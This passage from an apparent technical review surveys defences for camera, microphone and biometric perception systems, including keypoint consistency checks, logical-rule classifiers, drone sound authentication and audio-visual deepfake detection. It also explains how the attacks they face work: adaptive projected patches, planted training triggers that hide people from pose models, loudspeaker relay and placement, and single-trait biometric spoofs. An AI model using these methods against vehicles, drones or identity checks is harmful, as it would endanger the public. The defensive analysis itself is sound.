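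Errors in the keypoints caused 92% of the false alarms in driving and surveillance, for example when the pose model found two sets of keypoints for one person. In sports pictures, the detector often put a single box around an out-of-focus crowd in which the pose model found several people. Crowds are difficult for this design because one error anywhere in the frame makes the matching fail. If the pose model made independent errors on 1% of people, a frame with ten people would set off a false alarm almost 10% of the time.

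Muller and colleagues also tested three earlier defences, including PercepGuard, against hijacking and cooling-shrinking attacks. None of the three detected any attack. Moving a vehicle's box 200 pixels sideways resembled a lane change, which is normal motion for a vehicle.

### The cost to an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker has to move the box and the keypoints together. Projecting a fake pedestrian into the displaced box is not enough, because the real pedestrian's keypoints are still in the road without a box. Muller and colleagues therefore had a program search for the smallest change to the image that would fool the tracker and either put the keypoints in chosen positions or remove them.

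This attack always succeeds if the change can be any size, so the researchers measured how large the change had to be. They report that it was 21.9% larger than in a non-adaptive attack when VOGUES ran without the recurrent network, and 49.9% larger with it. In the paper's abstract, they instead state that adaptive attacks need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on attacking trackers. The section on adaptive attacks contains no derivation of that figure.

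The 49.9% that the paper reports as the increase over non-adaptive attacks is probably the size of the adaptive change itself. The same passage says that adaptive attacks changed the average pixel by 127.27 levels, plus or minus 8.43, on a scale of 255. As a share of the scale, that is 49.9% plus or minus 3.3%, exactly the figures given for the increase.

This reading would also make the factor of 30 plausible. A change 30 times smaller would be about four levels, which fits the paper's description of non-adaptive noise as almost imperceptible. If adaptive attacks were only 49.9% stronger, non-adaptive ones would change the average pixel by 85 levels, which would be easy to see.

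The factor of 30 could also be the ratio between two projector brightnesses. The researchers estimate that an adaptive attacker would need 9,000 lumens, and ProjectorCentral's *Optoma LV130* lists the model used in the trials at 300 lumens. Both explanations are inferences, because the paper does not explain the factor.

Muller and colleagues report that a 9,000-lumen projector costs about $13,000, and they estimate that a daytime attack would take 75,000 lumens and cost $375,000. The 75,000-lumen figure looks too low. Their formula makes the light required proportional to the ambient light, which is more than a hundred times stronger in daylight than it was in their trial. Yet their estimate of the lumens needed rises only about eightfold.

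VOGUES catches few adaptive attacks when the attacker can use unlimited light. In 40 simulated driving videos, the attacker could alter only surfaces that a projector could reach, but at any brightness. The attacks' success rate fell by only 15 percentage points, 10 because VOGUES detected the attack and 5 because the attack failed. In a set of 86 videos made with real equipment, VOGUES flagged every adaptive attack that fooled the detector or tracker, because the projected patterns were too weak to remove all the keypoints.

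Muller and colleagues add that such bright patterns would be conspicuous. They cite a user study in which nearly 98% of people could see changes of more than 32 levels. This helps if a driver can take over or a passer-by calls the police, but only passers-by can help when nobody is in the car.

### Different models, one camera

The pose models in VOGUES use different, more detailed features than the detector does. If they used similar features, a single patch might fool both by accident, and the keypoints would then support the false label. VOGUES detected the four digital attacks at the same rate, which suggests that this choice of models was effective against attackers who ignored the keypoints.

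Every model in VOGUES receives the same camera image, so the keypoints are not a separate channel. Darkness, glare, a dirty lens or an attacker with enough light can affect all the models at once. Muller and colleagues acknowledge that someone could defeat the system by darkening the whole video.

VOGUES also leaves creation attacks out of scope. A realistic picture of a person projected onto the road has a head, arms and legs in the right places, so the detector and the pose model will agree. VOGUES imitates how people recognise objects by their parts, and such a picture can fool people too.

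The defence doesn't catch convincing disguises, for the same reason. Someone in a camouflage suit may produce neither a box nor keypoints, and a fishing boat carrying explosives has the same visible parts as any other fishing boat. Motion may still expose some of these cases. A photograph of a person on the back of a truck has a person's keypoints, but at 30 miles an hour it fails the motion check by Man and colleagues.

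Extending VOGUES to a new class requires defining that class's keypoints. Muller and colleagues suggest using the corners of a traffic sign, or the corners and lit lamp of a traffic light, but they expect irregular objects such as trees to be difficult. A drone that fills only a few pixels would be harder still, since the camera cannot resolve its parts.

### Attacks on pose estimation

Pose models are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which earlier researchers used to make them report a chosen pose anywhere in the picture. According to Muller and colleagues, some keypoints, such as the head and neck, resist these attacks better than others, so the resulting poses tend to look unnatural. Under attack, one type of model loses some limbs, while another moves each keypoint separately and produces a warped body. The recurrent network in VOGUES is meant to detect such bodies.

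An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also hide people from the model. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) added a small patch as a trigger to a few training images and changed the keypoint labels of those images so that they no longer described a person. A model trained on this data works normally until the patch appears, and then fails to report the person.

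The false labels were hard to choose because a different pose would still indicate a person. For models that output positions directly, the researchers put all the keypoints at one point. For models that output a map of likely positions for each keypoint, they left the maps empty. They also designed labels that imitate a model's average output on landscapes without people. They tested the attack on four pose models and report that it had a high success rate, barely affected ordinary accuracy and largely survived existing defences.

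The attacker needs access to only a small part of the training data. They could break into the system that stores it, run the cloud service used for training, or post altered images online and wait for someone to collect them.

Planted triggers could disrupt a check like VOGUES in two ways. If the keypoints vanish but the detector still draws a box around the person, the mismatch raises an alarm, which an attacker might want in order to stop a car. If a second attack also suppresses the box, there is no mismatch to detect. The estimates of what an adaptive attacker must spend on projectors do not apply here, because a trigger in the training data can replace the bright light otherwise needed to remove the keypoints. Neither paper tests this combination.

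### Road signs and logical rules

VOGUES raises an alarm but does not correct the label. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) presents a system, KEMLP, that does so using the object's visible attributes. KEMLP adds detectors for the shape, colour and content of road signs to an ordinary sign classifier and connects them with logical rules.

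A preventative rule states what a class requires, such as "a stop sign is octagonal". A permissive rule states what is sufficient, such as "a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign". A factor graph, a model that links variables through such rules, then gives each possible answer a probability. For the question "is this a stop sign?", with $o=1$ for yes and $o=0$ for no,

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*[o=s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big).$$

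Here $s_*$ is the classifier's answer, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the outputs of the detectors for the permissive and preventative rules. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. The weights $w$ and the bias $b_o$ come from training examples.

Suppose the classifier has a weight of 1, the word rule 2 and the octagon rule 3, with no bias. An attacker makes the classifier label a speed limit sign as a stop sign, but the other detectors find neither the word nor an octagon. The word rule adds 2 to both answers because a missing word does not violate it. "Stop sign" also gets 1 from the classifier, for a total of 3. "Not a stop sign" also gets 3 from the octagon rule, for a total of 5, which gives it a probability of 0.88.

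In a test with physical attacks on stop signs, the classifier alone identified 5% of the attacked signs correctly, and KEMLP raised this to 87.5%. Both identified all the clean signs correctly. The accuracies are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test images. The gains were smaller against digital attacks that could alter every pixel slightly. The table gives the percentage of signs identified correctly.

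| Largest change per pixel, in levels of 255 | Classifier alone | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 67.3 | 85.4 |
| 8 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| 16 | 13.5 | 48.9 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 26.1 |

In these tests, the attacker knew everything about the main classifier but did not target the shape, colour or content detectors. The tests therefore did not measure how well KEMLP would resist an attacker who had full knowledge of the system and attacked the classifier and detectors together.

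Muller and colleagues compare VOGUES, which detected 98.48% of stop signs relabelled as pedestrians, with KEMLP, which they list with a 93.75% detection rate and no false alarms. But in the KEMLP paper, 93.75% is the average of 100% accuracy on clean signs and 87.5% on attacked ones. If Muller and colleagues took their figure from there, the two systems did not face the same test.

Gürel and colleagues also prove that enough rules can make the combined answer almost always right. In a simplified case, there are $n$ detectors of each kind, and each has a rate $\alpha$ of correct support and a rate $\epsilon$ of false support. Even if every attack fools the main classifier, accuracy is at least

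$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2}.$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, $\epsilon=0.2$ and five detectors of each kind, this comes to 97%. The proof assumes that the detectors' errors are independent once the true class is fixed, even during an attack. An attacker who computes one pattern to fool all ten detectors breaks this assumption.

Muller and colleagues use another theorem from the same paper to argue that VOGUES is more robust than the detector and tracker alone. They treat the pose model as a permissive check and the recurrent network as a preventative one. The theorem guarantees an improvement if

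$$\gamma > \sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha_*}},$$

where $\alpha_*$ is the accuracy of the original system over honest and attacked inputs, and $\gamma$ is a combined measure of how often all the models are right. With one check of each kind, $n=1$ and $\gamma$ cannot exceed 0.75, even if every model is perfect. The condition can then hold only if the original system is right less than a quarter of the time. VOGUES may still improve on a better system, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary, but the evidence for that comes from the tests and not from the theorem.

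### Size, texture, behaviour and neighbours

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, apply similar reasoning to moving road users. PhySense first estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera image, which gives its size, position, velocity and acceleration. It then collects four kinds of evidence:

- **Size.** The system compares each dimension with the sizes recorded for every class in existing datasets.
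- **Texture.** It describes the fine patterns in eight small regions of the object and passes them to a classifier, which can separate metal from clothing, for instance.
- **Behaviour.** A recurrent network identifies actions such as turning left, and fixed rules remove actions that the measured motion makes impossible.
- **Interactions.** Rules detect when two road users are reacting to each other, as when one car follows another or yields to a cyclist.

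Interactions between objects can help check an object's label, because a misclassified object still affects its neighbours. For example, a driver following a car keeps a distance from it regardless of how a camera labels the car.

PhySense combines the evidence in a conditional random field, a model that scores the labels of all the objects in a scene together. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for the labels $y$ with the highest total

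$$\sum_k \Big[\sum_f p(y_k \mid f) + w_1(y_k)\sum_b p_b(k)\Big] + \sum_{(k,j)} w_2(y_k, y_j).$$

The first term adds the probabilities that size and texture give to object $k$'s label. The second adds the probabilities of behaviours that belong to that label, and the third covers pairs of objects that interact. Training sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Because the formula adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, a forged texture can change an object's total by at most 1, and the other evidence may outweigh it. If the final label differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests its own label.

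With large patches, Yu and colleagues report these percentages:

| Data | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 99.65 | 98.34 | 5.14 |
| KITTI | 100 | 99.99 | 0 |
| Carla simulator | 99.88 | 98.86 | 5.05 |

The results with small patches were similar.

Yu and colleagues removed one kind of evidence at a time and retrained the system. The share of labels corrected fell from 98.3% to 88.6% without interactions, 87.0% without texture, 83.3% without behaviour and 70.2% without size, so size was the most useful attribute. A patch on a car does not change the car's real size, but PhySense estimates size from the same camera image that contains the patch. The size estimate is therefore harder to forge only as long as the three-dimensional model resists the attack.

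The researchers also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3 and tested printed, displayed and projected patterns. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets, mainly because passing objects blocked the camera's view. Screens and projectors often failed in daylight, so the researchers tested those attacks in garages and on dark roads.

Adaptive attackers tried three strategies against PhySense. When they tried to disrupt the texture and behaviour evidence, 12% of their patterns got past the system at least once, compared with 7% when they used only its final output as a guide. Attempts to exploit the way PhySense carries labels over from earlier frames all failed.

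These rates may understate the danger. For some parts of PhySense, an attacker cannot directly calculate which pixel changes would help, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which generates many patterns and keeps altering the best ones. The search was slow, and they say an attacker with more time and computing power could do better. An attacker might also replace those parts of PhySense with a smooth approximation and use a faster search.

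## Checking the label against sound

VOGUES, KEMLP and PhySense use only camera evidence. A microphone adds separate evidence, because an attacker who puts a patch on an object or repaints it does not change the sound it makes. How much this helps depends on what the system tests. The spectrum of a sound shows what kind of source made it, several microphones together show its direction, and its timing can show whether it belongs to the object in view. A recording of a drone played from a parked van can pass a spectrum test but still come from the wrong direction and at the wrong times.

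### Kind, direction and timing

A sound's spectrum is better for identifying the kind of source than the individual source. Wu and Zeng (2023), in *Turning Noises to Fingerprint-Free "Credentials"*, recorded a small hovering drone, a DJI Mavic Mini, and found that its strongest frequency rose from 348 Hz without a load to 412 Hz with a full one, because the blades have to spin faster to hold up more weight. A classifier trained to identify one particular drone by its unloaded sound could fail to recognise it after it picked up a parcel. Even when a classifier correctly labels a sound "drone" from a single microphone, the result shows only that something nearby sounds like a drone.

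Direction comes from small differences in arrival time. For a distant source and two microphones a distance $d$ apart, the delay between them is

$$\Delta t = \frac{d\,\sin\theta}{c},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle away from straight ahead and $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. If the microphones are half a metre apart, a sound from 30 degrees to one side reaches the nearer one 0.73 milliseconds early. Two microphones cannot separate front from back or high from low, but a larger array can, and software can then compare the result with the direction in which the camera sees the object.

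That comparison has to allow for the time sound takes to travel. Sound from a drone 200 metres away arrives 0.58 seconds late. If the drone is crossing the view at 20 metres per second, it has moved about 12 metres by then, and the sound seems to come from a point about 3 degrees behind it.

A timing test needs something visible that the sound should accompany, such as lips closing or a hand hitting a key. For a drone, this could be its climbs and descents. In one of Wu and Zeng's recordings, the pitch fell when the drone slowed its blades and sank, and rose when it sped them up and climbed. In principle, those movements could be tracked by camera and matched to the pitch, after subtracting the sound's travel time. The test would be of little use for a drone that hovers steadily, just as a motion check is of little use for a parked car.

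### Four ways to forge a sound

An attacker can replay a recording of a real source, synthesise a new sound such as a cloned voice, add an adversarial perturbation to the sound, or mask the true sound with a louder one. The table shows how each attack performs against the three tests.

| Forgery | Kind of source | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Passes if the loudspeaker reproduces the sound well | Passes only if the loudspeaker is in line with the object | Fails unless the object moves as the recorded one did |
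| Synthesis | Passes if the imitation is good | Same as replay | Can pass if the sound follows the object's movements |
| Adversarial perturbation | Passes if it works on the model in use | Same as replay, unless it also targets the direction estimate | Fails unless it also targets the timing test |
| Masking | Gives "background" or the masking sound's class | Points to the masking source | Leaves little to compare |

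Masking suits an attacker who wants a drone to pass as a bird, because the audio network at Halmstad would label a bird "background". A loudspeaker only adds to the rotor noise unless it cancels it, which would take an exactly opposite sound wave at every microphone. Making a quiet object sound like a drone is therefore easier than the reverse.

A loudspeaker can spoof the sound without changing the camera's image. Sound bends around obstacles, and an ordinary microphone picks it up from every direction, while a camera records only what is unobstructed and in its field of view. The loudspeaker can therefore be hidden behind a wall. It can also be much closer to the microphone than the object is. Sound intensity falls with the square of distance, so a loudspeaker 10 metres from the microphone needs only a hundredth of the acoustic power of a drone 100 metres away to be equally loud there.

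The direction test must be precise enough to expose this placement. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, a loudspeaker 20 metres away has to be within about 1.7 metres of the line to the object to pass. A loudspeaker on the ground will usually be too far from that line if the object is high in the air. A loudspeaker carried by the object will always be on the line, but it has to be louder than the object's own rotors.

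### Authenticating a drone by its own noise

Wu and Zeng's system, H2Auth, is for someone who has ordered a delivery and wants to know that the drone overhead is the one the company sent. The drone and the customer's phone each record three seconds of rotor noise, exchange the recordings over an encrypted link and compare them. If $x$ and $y$ are the two recordings, the comparison slides one along the other and looks for the largest value of

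$$c(l) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,y_{i-l}}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2\;\sum_i y_i^2}},$$

where $l$ is the shift. H2Auth calculates this in five narrow bands around the drone's strongest frequency, and a classifier turns the five values into a decision.

This tests timing more than spectrum, because both recordings must contain the same fluctuations at the same moments. Two drones of the same model sound much alike, but H2Auth accepted only 0.6% of 1,000 pairs in which Wu and Zeng compared one Mavic Mini's recording of itself with a phone's recording of another Mavic Mini. It accepted none when the genuine drone made small random movements. Across five drones, the false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 0.3% when the threshold was set to make them equal.

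Those figures are for drones without loudspeakers. In the first attack, Wu and Zeng played the same recorded drone noise to the drone and the phone so that both would record it. This fooled the comparison more than 95% of the time, but only when the sound exceeded 100 decibels at the drone, whose microphone sits right beside the rotors. Music and news rarely worked even at that volume, because they have little energy in the five bands.

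H2Auth therefore also checks the sound level at the drone. The Mavic Mini's own noise measured 99.3 decibels. Sound intensities add, so surroundings at 95 decibels, loud enough to damage hearing, would raise the total to 100.7 decibels. An attack at 100 decibels would raise it to 102.7. Wu and Zeng infer from how loud the attacks had to be that a threshold between these two totals stops every attack of this kind that would otherwise succeed, without rejecting honest customers.

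The margin is only 2 decibels, and the drone's own noise varied by 1.8 decibels either way. A drone at the loud end of that range in 95-decibel surroundings would measure 102.1 decibels, slightly more than the 101.9 of a drone at the quiet end under attack. This overlap matters little in ordinary places, because the lawn, party, town square and running lawnmower in the tests averaged 65 to 73 decibels, which adds almost nothing to the noise of the rotors.

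The level check does not stop a relay attack, in which the attacker records the genuine drone elsewhere and replays the sound live beside the customer's phone, because no extra sound reaches the genuine drone. The relay succeeded 95.5% of the time at 70 decibels, a thousandth of the intensity needed at the drone. This lower level is enough because the phone is several metres from any rotor.

To catch this attack, H2Auth tests whether the phone has recorded a loudspeaker. In an example recording of a live drone, about 75% of the power was below 500 Hz, compared with less than half when a loudspeaker was playing. Wu and Zeng trained the test on two loudspeakers and tried it on a third, in every combination, and report low error rates. They expect attackers to start altering recordings to pass this test, and respond in part that a recording prepared in advance cannot match a drone that moves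 at random. A live relay reproduces those movements, however, so only the loudspeaker test would be left to stop it.

H2Auth also has an advantage over most drone detectors because the genuine aircraft carries a second microphone. An airport cannot expect an intruder to send it a recording for comparison. H2Auth's range is also short. Errors increased as the phone moved from 4 to 8 metres away, and Wu and Zeng recommend about 5 metres.

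### Sound that misplaces a drone

*On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization* (Shor, Baskin and Bronstein, 2025) studies drones that use sound to find their own position indoors. Microphones around the drone record the sound of its rotors and the echoes from the walls, and a neural network uses these recordings to estimate where the drone is in the room.

The attacker has one fixed loudspeaker and complete knowledge of the network and the room's acoustics. A program adjusts the strengths of a set of steady tones to maximize the average error across the room. The frequencies fit the rotors' cycle, since a sound with a different rhythm would be easy to detect. The tones' amplitude and power are limited to at most half the clean signal's average.

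Shor and colleagues scale positions so that the room runs from 0 to 1, and report the error as a percentage of that range. In an apartment scene, the attack raised it from 4.87% to 37.4%. If this error is a distance, always guessing the middle of a square room would give about 41%, so the network did only slightly better than that. Random noise alone did much less harm, raising the error to 14.7% at the strongest level they tried.

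The loudspeaker's position made almost no difference to the results. In some tests the attacker could choose a false position, and the network placed the drone near it regardless of where the drone really was. Other attempts of this kind failed.

The defence uses the drone's control over its own rotors. Let $r(t)$ be the rotor sound that reaches a microphone and $p(t)$ the attacker's sound. If the drone delays all its rotors by $j$ time steps, the rotor sound at time $j$ is the same as the undelayed sound at time 0. The microphone therefore records

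$$r(0) + p(j) \quad\text{with the delay, and}\quad r(0) + p(0) \quad\text{without it.}$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $p(j) - p(0)$. Repeating this for every $j$ recovers the attacker's waveform except for the unknown constant $p(0)$, which Shor and colleagues set to zero. After the drone subtracted the recovered waveform from its recordings, the error fell below 6%.

Recovering one waveform takes several seconds, during which the attacker's sound must not change. The tests used modelled rooms, two-dimensional positions and a single loudspeaker that did not react to the defence. Someone listening for another person's drone with a microphone could not use this method, because they do not control its rotors.

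Neither study tests identification by fused sound and vision. H2Auth has no camera, and Shor and colleagues' system estimates position rather than class. The studies show that a loudspeaker can control the result of a microphone-only system, but they don't show how often a camera would correct that result.

### Scoring whether sound and picture agree

Most research on matching sound to a visible source deals with talking faces. Tian, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Deepfake Detection Through Explicit Intra-Modal and Cross-Modal Inconsistency Discovery*, describe a clear version of the method. They divide a clip into $T$ short windows. One network turns the picture in window $t$ into a list of numbers $v_t$, another turns the sound into $a_t$, and both lists have length 1 as vectors. The product $v_t \cdot a_t$ is then high when sound and picture agree, and the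 score for the clip is the average

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \cdot a_t.$$

A low score marks the clip as suspect. The networks learn only from genuine videos. They learn to match each window's picture to its own sound more closely than to the sound from any other window of the same clip, and to match each window's sound to its own picture in the same way.

Suppose three windows of a genuine clip give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, so $S$ is 0.80. If someone delays the sound by one window, each picture's matching sound comes one window later. The formula now compares each picture with the wrong sound, and the score might drop to 0.1. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) plots all the pairs of windows as a grid. Genuine clips produce an unbroken bright diagonal, while in crude forgeries the bright areas lie well away from it. Subtle forgeries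 are harder to separate from genuine clips, so the paper's method creates slightly mismatched clips to train on.

Tian and colleagues tested their check on FakeAVCeleb, a standard set of forged celebrity videos. They report the AUC, the probability that the check scores a random genuine clip above a random forged one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC averaged 95.6% for clips with a forged picture and was 99.65% for real video with a cloned voice.

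Results on such datasets can overstate how well a detector works. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) warns that detectors can exploit accidental features of a dataset, such as a moment of silence at the start of the forged clips. A network trained only on genuine video cannot learn that silence means "forged", although silence over moving lips would still lower its score. As its title suggests, the paper also looks beyond rough timing, since a mouth can open and close at the right moments and still form different words from those in the audio.

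Tian and colleagues also argue that forgeries made by transferring one person's facial movements to another's face must leave a trace. *Unsupervised Multimodal Deepfake Detection Using Intra- and Cross-Modal Inconsistencies* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, bases this on an inequality from information theory:

$$I(V;Y) \le I(V;M) + H(Y \mid M).$$

$I(V;Y)$ measures how much information a forged video $V$ contains about an identity $Y$, and $I(V;M)$ measures how much it contains about facial motion $M$. A low $I(V;M)$ is taken to mean that the forger can transfer motion freely. $H(Y \mid M)$ is the uncertainty about identity left once the motion is known. If that uncertainty were zero, a forger could not keep the identity consistent and also transfer motion freely.

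There is only weak evidence that it is near zero. A classifier that received only facial movements named the right person out of 5,994 in 9.9% of videos. That is about 600 times better than chance, so motion carries some information about identity, but the classifier was wrong in about 90% of videos. The inequality allows a good forgery unless a much better classifier is possible.

### Attacks on speech recognition

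In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, an early test of synchrony as a defence against adversarial perturbations, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) attacked models that recognise speech from the voice and the lips together. They expected the added noise to weaken the correlation between sound and picture, which they measured with a synchronisation confidence score.

Such scores usually come from sliding the sound back and forth against the picture. If $D(k)$ is the distance between their embeddings (the lists of numbers from the two networks) at shift $k$, the confidence is

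$$\text{median}_k\, D(k) - \min_k D(k).$$

In a genuine clip, one shift fits much better than the rest, so the confidence is high. Noise makes the best shift stand out less.

This defence works only if the attack disturbs synchrony as a side effect. An adaptive attacker could compute a perturbation that fools the recogniser and also preserves the confidence score.

Models that judge whether sound and picture belong together can also be attacked directly. *Push-Pull* (2022) found that perturbing the sound, the picture or both could fool models that decide whether a person on screen is the one speaking.

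### Forged faces with good lip-sync

Forgers now have generators designed to make a face move in time with speech. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *X-AVDT*, used such generators to build a dataset, MMDF. It has 28,800 clips, half of them genuine, and uses three generators for training and three different ones for testing. On a common measure of lip-sync confidence, its forgeries score 7.36, against 5.87 for FakeAVCeleb and 3.32 for an older set, FaceForensics++.

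AVH-Align, an existing detector that judges how well sound and picture line up, failed on forgeries with better lip-sync. Its published version had an AUC of 93.5% on FakeAVCeleb but only 50.3% on MMDF, which is no better than guessing. On clips from one generator, HunyuanAvatar, the AUC fell to 34.5%, meaning that the detector scored the forged clip as more genuine than the real one in about two out of three pairs. Flagging clips with low agreement would therefore have mostly flagged genuine ones.

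Other checks on sound and picture did not fail in the same way. AVAD, which looks for unusual patterns of synchrony, scored about 75% on both FakeAVCeleb and HunyuanAvatar's clips. Retraining AVH-Align on MMDF raised its AUC there to 81.4%, but it then scored only 54.2% on FakeAVCeleb.

Kim and colleagues' own detector, X-AVDT, examines a clip using Hallo, a generator that animates a portrait to fit a voice recording. Hallo is a diffusion model, which creates video by removing noise in many small steps. X-AVDT runs it backwards to turn the clip into noise, then forwards to reconstruct the clip. Forged clips tend to change less in this process than genuine ones, so the detector uses the difference between the original and the reconstruction as evidence. It also uses evidence from Hallo's cross-attention layers, which link the sound to regions of the face. A separate network combines the two.

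| AUC (%) on MMDF test clips | AniPortrait | MegActor-Σ | HunyuanAvatar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVH-Align, as published | 74.9 | 51.2 | 34.5 | 50.3 |
| AVH-Align, retrained | 98.9 | 67.9 | 75.9 | 81.4 |
| RealForensics, retrained | 97.5 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 92.4 |
| X-AVDT | 99.1 | 90.2 | 97.8 | 95.3 |

X-AVDT's overall AUC fell from 95.3% to 88.2% without the cross-attention evidence, and to 90.2% without the reconstruction evidence. The link between sound and face therefore contributes a good deal, but part of the result comes from traces that generators leave in the picture. The 13.1% accuracy improvement claimed in the abstract appears to be relative, since X-AVDT reached 92.0% and retrained RealForensics 81.3%, a difference of 10.7 percentage points.

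MegActor-Σ, the generator whose fakes are hardest for X-AVDT to detect, makes a generated face repeat the movements in the person's own video. These movements come from a real performance and already fit the voice, which may be why checking synchrony helps so little in detecting the fakes.

Twenty-four volunteers who watched with the sound on were right 71.9% of the time overall, and 58.3% of the time on HunyuanAvatar's clips. The X-AVDT detector did much better, but it takes about a minute to process 16 frames, which is less than a second of video. It also works less well when there is no speech or there are several speakers. Kim and colleagues tested it against compression, blur, noise and dropped frames, but these distortions were not tailored to the detector, as an attacker's would be.

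### Sound and picture from one generator

The generators in MMDF fit a face to existing sound or alter the face in an existing video. Newer generators create video and sound together. *MVAD* (2025), a dataset for detecting such clips, credits Google's Veo 3 with pioneering synchronised generation and describes OpenAI's Sora 2 as producing dialogue, lip movements and background sound together. If a generator learned perfectly how sound accompanies movement, a synchrony check could not detect its clips.

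Measurements from the past year suggest that these generators were still far from that. *Omni-Judge* (2026) scores Sora 2 at 3.41 and Veo 3 at 3.60 for synchronisation, while both score about 4 for the general match between sound and picture. In one example, Sora 2 produced speech without lip movements, and in another, Veo 3 produced the sound of typing while the hands stayed still.

*BRITE* (2026) tested video generators on implausible scenes and found that synchronisation was the weakest point overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sora 2 scored 0.76 for producing the right sound but 0.55 for synchronising it, and Veo 3.1 scored 0.69 and 0.63. The paper describes the generated sound as a loose layer on top of the picture. Ordinary scenes may be easier, because generators have more examples to learn from.

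How well generated sound synchronises with video also depends on the subject. *VABench* (2025) gives Sora 2 a desynchronisation score (lower is better) of 0.47 for music and 0.61 for human sounds, but about 0.8 for animals and outdoor environments. A timing check might therefore work better on a generated bird or drone than on a generated person speaking, provided the scene contains movements that the sound should follow.

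*Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) compared six generators on 185 prompts describing physical events, and ranked Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 highest and the openly available LTX-2 lower. It also found that older synchrony measures gave unstable rankings, so relying on any one score is risky.

Sound can expose a generated clip that looks real. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) shows clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 that an AI judge classified as real without the sound but as generated with it. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens. According to *BabelFake* (2026), forgeries that fool people may still contain mismatches between sound and picture that a detector can use.

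The scores for Sora 2 and Veo measure the quality of generated clips. They aren't enough to calculate a detection rate, which also requires scores for genuine clips and a threshold that flags few genuine clips. An average also understates what an attacker can do, because an attacker can generate many clips and use the best one. If one clip in ten passes a synchrony check, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one that passes.

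For an uploaded video, the sound and picture in the file may be the only evidence. A live system has its own microphones, so the attacker has to play the generated clip through a screen and a loudspeaker. Perfect synchrony would not help the attacker if the loudspeaker were in the wrong place, and even a correctly placed loudspeaker might be detectable at close range from its distortion.

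## When one channel is forged

A common argument for using several channels is that an attacker would have to forge all of them. If a loudspeaker imitates an object's sound but the camera and radar still record the object accurately, those two channels should outweigh the false one. Researchers who identify people by face and fingerprint were testing this argument by 2009, since it takes little skill to print a photograph of someone's face or make a cast of their finger.

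### Fake faces and fingerprints

A system that uses several traits scores how well each one matches, combines the scores, and accepts the person if the result is above a threshold. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, studied what happens when an attacker successfully forges one trait. They simulated the attacks without making any fakes, drawing the forged trait's scores from those of genuine users. This assumes that a forged trait scores exactly like the real one, and under that assumption, one forged trait could be enough to pass. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, reported that false acceptances rose dramatically when an attacker forged either the face or the fingerprint. They also pointed out that every added trait gives an attacker one more trait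 to try to forge.

Real fakes are rarely perfect. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, confirmed that a single real fake could get an attacker accepted, but found that the assumption of a perfect fake can be too pessimistic. In a later study, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, modelled the score of a fake as

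$$S_F = \alpha\,S_G + (1-\alpha)\,S_I,$$

where $S_G$ is a genuine user's score, $S_I$ is an ordinary impostor's score, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that describes how good the fake is. In their data, $\alpha$ averaged 0.08 for the weakest group of fake fingerprints, 0.40 for the best group, and 0.91 for the most effective photographs of faces.

They then tested ten fusion rules on newer fakes not used to build the model. They set each rule to reject 2% of genuine users and counted how often it accepted an impostor who forged one trait and presented their own for the other. The table gives the percentage of impostors accepted for six rules. The simulated fakes imitate the most effective ones in the earlier data.

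| Fusion rule | No fake | Fake fingerprint | Fake face | Simulated fingerprint | Simulated face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 23.2 | 15.3 | 31.8 | 39.5 |
| Product | 0.0 | 23.4 | 4.9 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| Minimum | 3.8 | 53.5 | 9.3 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0 | 37.8 | 3.1 | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 49.8 | 4.0 | 47.4 | 55.1 |
| Classifier trained on simulated fakes | 0.0 | 17.9 | 19.1 | 25.0 | 30.7 |

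One fake fingerprint got 18% to 54% of impostors accepted, while almost none passed without it. The fake faces were less successful because they were poor imitations, with an average $\alpha$ of 0.33.

The product rule did about as well as the sum or better. An attacker who wants to pass as someone else has to raise a score, which cannot go above 1, while the low score from the attacker's own face or finger keeps the product low. In the earlier example, the attacker wanted to exclude the true identity, and one forged score near zero overrode two honest ones because a product sets no limit on how much a low score counts.

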